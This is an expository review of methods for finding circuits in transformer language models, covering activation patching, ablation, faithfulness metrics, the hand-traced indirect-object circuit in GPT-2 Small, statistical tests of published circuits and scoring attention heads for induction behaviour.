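# Hypothesis-Driven and Open-Ended Search for Circuits in Neural Networks

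## What circuits are and what a search for them assumes

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the values and connections inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose parameters, or weights, are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. To find out how a language model picks the right name to end a sentence, a researcher therefore has to recover the procedure from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on a particular input. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

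A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers search for circuits in two broad ways. In a targeted, or hypothesis-driven, search, they start with a named mechanism and test whether the model contains it. In an open-ended search, they start without a named mechanism and use the method to find a candidate. Few studies are purely one or the other, because researchers must make some decisions before running even the most open method, such as whether to treat the model as a collection of neurons or of larger parts.

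### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. For the token at position i, the update in layer l is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its MLP layer. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream.

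An attention head moves information between positions. It weights each token up to the current one, and adds a transformed mixture of what it reads there to the residual stream at the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through two linear transformations with a non-linear function between them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

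Every component adds its output to the same stream, so a component in layer 5 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote. Circuit researchers therefore also draw edges between layers that are not neighbours. Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-head circuit that Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in a toy model in 2021. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". A previous-token head records, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". A later head, called the induction head, attends from the second "D" to that position and raises the logit of "urs". The two heads are the circuit's nodes, and they are connected by one edge.

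Unlike heads and MLP layers, features are not specified by the architecture. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. For example, a model might encode "animal" and "pet" on the token "dog". Single neurons make poor features because many respond to unrelated things, for example both French and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. To separate these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent the activations using a small number of active features.

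The nodes of a circuit can be features or whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers. Chris Olah and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2020, defined circuits in terms of features, and later authors extended the term to components. Some authors also include a test in the definition. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, requires the subgraph to be sufficient to produce the behaviour, which has to be checked by an experiment on the model.

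### Activation patching

In the basic experiment, activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the right answer is "Paris". The altered prompt, called "corrupted" in the literature, is "The Colosseum is in", and the right answer is "Rome". The experiment takes three runs of the model.

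1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the value saved in step 1.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Here that means the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the altered prompt, and 2.0 on the altered prompt after patching one head. The patch has moved it by 3.0 out of a possible 4.0:

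(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

The researcher repeats the third run for each remaining head to map where the model carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

If two heads carry the same information, patching either one may recover most of the difference, and the percentages then add up to more than 100, so the 75% is not the head's share of a fixed total. Some of the recovery may also come from damage to the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that merely breaks the model will tend to lower the wrong answer's logit, since the altered prompt favours that answer. In the example above, a patch that left "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits would bring the difference to 0 and so score 25%, even if it carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. They advise looking at the two logits separately.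 They still trust the logit difference more than other measures, because it ignores components that raise both answers equally and, unlike a probability, changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds to the residual stream.

The swap also works in the other direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the altered run and shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising copies altered activations into the clean run and shows which components are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that the two methods can identify different components. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron reads the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the altered prompt, noising either part breaks the completion, but denoising finds only the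 neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, while the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution.

Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If either of two heads is enough, noising just one changes nothing, but denoising reveals both. Real models contain backup heads, which contribute little until something disrupts the main head, so a study that patches in only one direction can miss components that matter.

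The researcher first has to choose the altered prompt, and that choice limits what the experiment can find. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark. Patching it with activations from an Italian version locates components that track the language, and may not affect factual recall. A component that encodes only that the answer should be a city behaves the same way in both landmark prompts, so swapping their activations cannot detect it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. Even a sweep over every attention head therefore begins with the researcher deciding which contrast to explain.

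### Removing components

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by overwriting it with a neutral value. The simplest choice is zero, but a head may never output zero in normal operation, and the model can then fail because it is in a state that never occurred in training. Random noise has the same problem. The component's mean over many prompts is closer to normal, but not always close enough. For example, if a component's usual values lie on a circle, their mean falls inside the circle, where none of those values lie. Resample ablation avoids this by taking the value from another real input, which makes it the same as the noising form of activation patching.

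This choice affects the results. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, to find where it recalls facts. When they corrupted the prompt by adding noise to the subject's tokens, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak largely disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping tokens, though they do not call the noise result false, and later work has mostly followed their recommendation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text by human preference, makes noising with a real contrasting text the default and labels zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

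*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people and a gift, whatever the model does to handle English still works after the ablation and never shows up as part of the circuit. This helps isolate a narrow task, but it also means that the finished circuit could not do the task alone.

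### Faithfulness

A list of important heads is not yet a tested circuit. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains, a quantity called faithfulness. The formula now in common use, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give it, is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

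Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The calculation is the same as in the patching example, but with a whole circuit in place of one head. If m(G) = 3.0 and m(∅) = −1.0, a circuit with m(C) = 2.6 scores 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9.

The score can rise above 1 or fall below 0. Some heads consistently push against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model. For example, m(C) = 3.4 gives a score of 1.1. A circuit that favours the wrong answer more strongly than the empty circuit does has a negative score, so m(C) = −1.4 gives −0.1. This happens in practice when a circuit is run on a task it does not fit. Rai, Geva and Yao, for instance, got −0.17 when they ran a circuit for addition on questions about which object is in which box.

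A faithfulness score near 1 can arise by cancellation, which is harder to notice than a score above 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the whole behaviour, and in 2024 they called this an unsolved problem. The problem reflects a disagreement about what a circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help a model do a task and for finding every part that affects the task, whether it helps or hurts. They split the measure into two scores. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and it rewards helpful parts. The second is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and it penalises any departure from the full model in either direction.

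*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods, uses both scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second because a method that correctly identifies harmful components adds them to its circuits early, which lowers f and makes the method look worse. The objection seems fair for small circuits, where a strong harmful head may be added long before the helpful heads that outweigh it. Other papers, including *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), define faithfulness as a distance from the full model, where lower is better, so a faithfulness figure is very hard to interpret without its formula.

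Even with the formula settled, the number depends on how the researcher ablates. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the units;
- whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether the swap destroys the clean signal or restores it;
- whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else.

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They concluded that published scores depend on the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. The score also doesn't measure how few components a circuit uses, since the full model trivially scores 1. Recovering 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components is a stronger finding than recovering 90% with 10%.

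### Two senses of "template"

Circuit researchers usually work with hundreds of prompts, which they generate from prompt templates, sentence frames with slots that pose the same task each time they are filled. The best-known set of templates is for the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Miller and colleagues describe this set as 15 sentence frames into which the experimenter puts two names, in either order. The altered prompts use the same frames with three different names, so no name repeats and no answer is correct.

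A mechanism template is a description of a known mechanism together with a test for its presence in another model. An induction head, for example, attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. To test for one, a researcher feeds the model a string of random tokens twice in a row and checks whether any head attends in that way during the repeat. The tokens are random so that grammar or meaning cannot explain the pattern.

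Filling in a prompt template requires no knowledge of how the model solves the task. A mechanism template presupposes an answer from an earlier study, and it is useful only to the extent that models share mechanisms, a property called universality. The evidence for universality is mixed. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that induction heads recur across models and scales. But Rai and colleagues cite a comparison of five GPT-2 models in which only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the others.

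### What each search fixes in advance

A researcher can decide up to three things before a search begins: the behaviour to explain, the units to explain it with, and the mechanism. The common methods differ in how many of these they leave open, so "targeted" and "open-ended" are two ends of a scale.

| Kind of search | Behaviour | Units of analysis | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis tested by hand | Fixed | Fixed, often attention heads | Fixed: named first, then tested |
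| Automated circuit discovery | Fixed by a dataset and a metric | Fixed, usually heads and MLP layers | Open |
| Attribution graph | Fixed to one prompt and one output | Learned features | Open |
| Feature scan | Open | Fixed, usually learned features | Open |

In automated circuit discovery, the researcher supplies the prompts, the altered prompts and the metric. A program then measures the effect of each edge, or estimates it from gradients to save time, and returns a subgraph. A person still has to work out what the subgraph computes. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and shows how features influence one another and the output. In a feature scan, the researcher goes through a model's features and labels each one based on the text that activates it most strongly. The researcher doesn't choose a behaviour to explain beforehand, but the scan can only find features that the sample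 of text activates.

Every row has an entry in the units column, so that column deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of unit as a step that comes before any search. Researchers can search single neurons exhaustively because they are already part of the model, but single neurons are often hard to interpret. Directions that combine many neurons can be easier to interpret, but finding them requires training an extra module, such as a sparse autoencoder.

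The technique used to interpret the units further limits what a search can find. One popular technique converts intermediate activations into vocabulary scores, which shows only information that directly affects the next-token prediction. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may well have encoded that "nourriture" is French in its intermediate activations, but this technique would probably not show it.

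The published labels do not match this scale. Rai and colleagues apply "targeted" and "open-ended" only to the study of features. In a targeted feature study, the researcher guesses a feature, such as "this is Python code", and typically trains a small classifier, called a probe, to check whether the activations encode it. An open-ended study has an observing step, often with a sparse autoencoder, and an explaining step, in which a person or another language model labels the features found. Rai and colleagues give a reason for open-ended study, which is that models may encode features nobody would think to guess. For circuits, their review describes one workflow, in which the researcher chooses a behaviour and a dataset, locates the components, and only then forms hypotheses about what each component does.

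Heimersheim and Nanda call sweeps that generate hypotheses "exploratory" and tests of a finished circuit "confirmatory". By that usage automated discovery is exploratory, and Miller and colleagues describe it as working "without human input". Rai, Geva and Yao call the same programs hypothesis-driven, partly because the researcher chooses the task. Their main complaint, though, is about an unstated hypothesis that the model handles every example of the task by one mechanism. Because the programs average their scores over the whole dataset, they return a single circuit even if the model uses more than one mechanism.

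Automated discovery does not name an algorithm in advance, but in its usual form it assumes there is only one. Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the examples by their attribution patterns before looking for circuits, which removes this assumption. The researcher still chooses the dataset and the units.

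## Tracing the indirect-object circuit by hand

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model does this by tracing the answer back through 26 of its 144 attention heads. They call the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is its subject. They worked by hand, repeatedly sweeping over all the heads to find the few that mattered for the next step, guessing from the attention patterns what those heads did, and designing an experiment to test the guess.

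### The task and the altered prompts

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a person can write down an algorithm for it: list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. So they started with a candidate mechanism, but they did not know which heads would carry it out or what information those heads would pass on.

The prompts came from 15 sentence frames, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short hand-made list. Each of these words was a single token, which kept the positions aligned across prompts. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the prompts.

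The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to many words that are not names. The logit difference ignores those words, so the study explains how the model picks between two names, not how it predicts that a name should come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) makes the model look less reliable than the logit difference does. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task, presumably because the right name had to beat every other token.

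Wang and colleagues patched activations from the three-name altered prompts, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its mean over altered prompts from the same frame. A mean over the original prompts would have removed too little, because every original prompt repeats a name. The mean would still have encoded that some name repeats, which is half of the solution.

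### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, swapping one head's activation can change the output of every later head. The final score then mixes the head's own contribution with the effects of those changes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one connection at a time. The researcher picks a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to some later heads or the final residual stream. The measurement takes four runs.

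1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its value from run 1 and hold every other head at its value from run 2. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the original prompt a last time, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver recompute.

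The change in logit difference between run 2 and run 4 measures how much the model relies on that connection. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this change is the head's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Run 3 recomputes the MLP layers, so whatever an MLP does between sender and receiver counts as part of the connection. Because of this choice of units, the finished circuit contains only attention heads.

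### From the answer back to the names

The first sweep used the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. At the last position of the prompt, these heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59.

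Wang and colleagues guessed that the three heads, which they called name-movers, copy whatever name they attend to, and they tested this in two ways. First, they found that over 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, they bypassed the attention pattern by passing the residual stream at a name through the head's output weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The second test is stronger because it checks what the head would do with any name it attended to.

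Wang and colleagues next asked why the name-movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at every position it can read. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value determines what the head copies. They set aside the values because the heads seemed to copy their input plainly, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence, they reasoned, for its key to contain much about the task. They then made the name-movers' queries the receiver and swept again. The argument about keys is plausible, but they used this judgement to narrow the search before taking any measurement.

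Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name-movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because in normal operation they steer the name-movers away from the subject's name. The S-inhibition heads could do this by passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from specially built prompts. Outputs from prompts with random names in the same order carry the right position and an irrelevant name, and they lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from prompts with the first two names swapped carry the right name and the wrong position, and they lowered it to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". Six such combinations fit the formula

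logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for a right, irrelevant or reversed name. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The model relies more on where the first "John" stood than on the name itself, which the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from other heads. The next sweep, with their values at the second "John" as the receiver, found four more heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token just after the first "John", as induction heads do, and they passed the induction test on repeated random tokens. Earlier work had shown that induction heads depend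 on previous-token heads, so the researchers knew to look for those next and found 2.2 and 4.11. A further sweep, over the S-inhibition heads' keys, added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less distinct attention patterns.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repeat |
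| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Mark the same repeat by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name-movers are missing |

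The classes add up to 26 heads. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, which accepted the paper, gives 28, but the full paper, including its tables, consistently gives 26. The paper also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at every token position. The circuit contains 18% of the model's heads.

The evidence is thinner for the early heads than for the name-movers. Wang and colleagues say that they left out several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not work out how the induction heads produce position information. In the original account of induction, such heads instead predict the next token. The MLPs are another gap in the explanation. Removing any one MLP layer other than the first does little harm, but removing all the later ones lowers the model's logit difference to −1.1.

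### The negative and backup heads

Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the model's preference for the right answer, a role the three-step algorithm doesn't include. The first sweep revealed them because it recorded effects in both directions, and patching them raised the logit difference. These heads resemble name-movers with the sign flipped. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

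A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained head 10.7 more fully in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying it on ordinary web text. They sampled places where removing the head changed the model's predictions most, and found the same pattern in 80% of them. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier occurrence, and it lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable. When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. The label "negative name-mover" was accurate for the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, where names were the only words to suppress, but the head has little to do with names as such.

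Wang and colleagues found the backup heads during a routine check. Each class in the circuit had several members, so they ablated all three name-movers at once to see whether they had missed a copy. The logit difference dropped by only 5%. Repeating path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers kept the eight strongest that were not already in another class, using a threshold of 2% that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

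Copy suppression explains part of this compensation. If the name-movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have no prediction to suppress, so they stop lowering the score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work by some other mechanism.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the model cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar ablations on a language model trained without it, and a later attention layer still increased its effect to make up for a missing one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families on general text, so it is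 not specific to indirect-object sentences. They measure it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

The observed repair was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, sometimes overshooting so that the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, without involving a backup head.

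### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit with every other head ablated. The result was 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The 87% is a plain ratio, without the correction for an empty circuit that later became common. A table in their appendix appears to start from a lower value for the intact circuit, 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's.

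The backup heads had shown them that a circuit can score well on faithfulness while missing parts the model could use. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for a task, and either is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will get perfect faithfulness and half an explanation. Wang and colleagues added the criterion of completeness to catch this. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they remove K from both the circuit and the model, and compute the incompleteness score

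|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where the backslash means "without". A complete circuit has a low score for every K, because it breaks in the same way as the model. In the two-circuit example, let K be the whole circuit that the researcher found. The circuit then has nothing left, but the model carries on with its second one, and the score is high.

There are too many sets to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. They then ran a greedy search, which builds a set one head at a time to make the score as bad as possible. The circuit fails this version of the test badly, with some sets scoring as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mix heads from several classes, and the paper gives no simple explanation for them.

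Minimality covers the opposite mistake, of including heads that do nothing. For each head v, the researcher looks for a set K such that removing v on top of K makes a clear difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

With three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 1.01. Removing the fourth, head 8.10, lowers the score to 0.24. The difference of 0.77 is about 22% of the model's score of 3.56. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% on this measure, and Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that they had not included irrelevant parts.

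The threshold is low, though. Two of the backup heads barely pass, with a change of 0.04, and the researchers could choose a different K for each head to bring out its effect. The score also ignores whether removing a head raises or lowers the logit difference. Name-mover 9.6 passes with a K for which removing it raises the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The researchers also assembled a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and those with less clear-cut roles. Its distance from the full model was only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the 26-head circuit. It is less complete, however, because it performs much worse than the model when random sets of heads or whole classes are removed from both. The greedy search produced similarly bad scores for the two circuits. It is therefore hard to claim more than that the extra 13 heads make the account more complete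 under the removals the researchers thought to try.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

Wang and colleagues had only their simpler circuit as a reference point for judging the distance of 0.46. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues provided more reference points in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by turning similar criteria into statistical tests. They used three strict tests.

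- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to fall short of it. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of one half.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the score of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it. They required each connection to beat 90% of such additions.

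They ran the tests on six published circuits. Two came from small transformers with weights compiled from known code, so the right circuit was known in advance. One of these transformers reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of a given token. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer toy transformer, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, comes from a four-layer one. The last two circuits come from GPT-2 Small. One identifies indirect objects, and the other picks a year later than a given one.

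| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is doubtful because an appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections were significant. Both circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test.

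The equivalence result was close to inevitable for the indirect-object circuit, because a circuit that averages 87% of the model's score will usually score lower than the model on a given prompt. It outperformed the model on 24% of prompts, the highest figure among the four circuits from trained models. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little change in faithfulness, and about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit. This is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who tested whether each head mattered under some favourable condition, while Shi and colleagues tested individual connections in the intact circuit. Shi and colleagues also replaced missing activations with values from single altered prompts rather than means, and scores of this kind depend on the replacement used.

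The indirect-object circuit did well on easier comparisons. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those 90% the size of the whole model. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. But when activations from altered prompts replaced the originals, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, so Shi and colleagues warn against relying on knockout scores by themselves. They also point out a weakness in two of the strict tests, equivalence and independence. A circuit passes these tests when the data fail to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

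On this evidence, Wang and colleagues found a real and unusual part of the model, but their circuit includes some unnecessary connections and is missing some pieces.

### Predictions and blind spots

Tracing the circuit by hand produces an explanation that people can read and challenge. If the model identifies John because his name repeats, repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

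The prediction got the direction of the effect right, but the algorithm does not explain its size. Taken literally, the algorithm would drop both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked "Mary" higher more than three quarters of the time. The researchers saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the prompts they had studied. They also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

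Averages hide failures even within the original sentence frames. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 Small on all 9 million or so prompts that the word lists allow in one of the two name orders. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.35% of them, about 125,000 prompts, and the errors cluster. When Lisa is the giver and Katie is the recipient, the mean logit difference is 0.02, compared with about 1.8 for Lisa with other recipients. A circuit derived from the average prompt does not explain why Lisa causes problems. Other researchers have since studied whether the model uses the same heads when the sentence is built differently.

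Tracing the circuit by hand was also laborious. Wang and colleagues had to design separate experiments for almost every class of head, and they still did not explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns. Nor did their explanation simply carry over to GPT-2 Medium, the next model up. In a first look at that model, they again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

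Later researchers have used the circuit often, including as a known answer for testing programs that search for circuits automatically. It may now be too famous for some of these uses, because an AI agent that appears to discover it may just be remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes from memory, though it misattributes the work to Anthropic and lists 5.8, one of the less clear-cut heads, as a standard induction head in place of 5.5.

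The search also depended on Wang and colleagues already knowing that GPT-2 Small completes such sentences correctly. That knowledge let them write the prompts, the altered prompts and the metric. They could not have used path patching to study a behaviour for which they had no prompts.

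## Looking for catalogued attention heads in other models

Researchers who know what an attention head does in one model can look for similar heads in another without tracing a whole circuit again. Wang and colleagues did this when they used a test from earlier work to confirm that two heads in GPT-2 Small were induction heads. Researchers now have a small catalogue of head types, many with their own tests, and can run a targeted search by working through it.

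### Turning the induction head into a test

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how to test a transformer for induction heads. In the two-head induction circuit, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, and the induction head uses those records in a later layer.

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They chose a definition based on behaviour because the mechanism is hard to determine from the weights of a large model with MLP layers. In small models without MLPs, they could examine both behaviour and weights,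 and the behavioural scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a version of the prefix-matching score that is easy to work out by hand. Take n random tokens, write them out twice, and average the attention that the head pays from each token in the repeat to the token that came next the first time:

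score = (1/n) × Σ attention(from the repeat of token i, to token i + 1)

They use 50 tokens and average over 1,000 sequences. Here is a shorter example with made-up attention weights for the sequence "lamp seven green oak lamp seven green oak".

| Token in the repeat | Token that followed it before | Attention paid there |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | seven | 0.9 |
| seven | green | 0.8 |
| green | oak | 0.7 |
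| oak | lamp | 0.6 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75, and a perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens up to the current one would score 0.16 on this sequence, but only about 0.014 on a sequence of 50 tokens repeated once. A head that attended only to the earlier copy of the same token, as a duplicate-token head does, would score 0.

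Copying needs a separate calculation from prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues take the head's direct contribution to the logits, keep only the increases, and measure what share of them goes to the attended token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also scores the two properties separately. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use prefix matching alone because they argue that less relevant heads often copy too. This takes less computation, but it tests only where a head attends.

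The test is easy to apply to new models, including those that process sound. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, which handles both text and speech tokens. The paper reports that prefix-matching heads are distributed similarly for text, speech and a mixture of the two, though the scores vary in strength.

Deciding what counts as a match is harder. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. Yin and Steinhardt instead take the top 2% of heads in every model. This cutoff always selects some heads, so it cannot show that a model has no induction heads.

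Even a clear match is only the beginning of an explanation, and a researcher who stops there can make three different errors:

- The head matches the template but does something else in the behaviour under study.
- The head does what the template describes but is not responsible for the behaviour.
- Something absent from the catalogue produces the behaviour.

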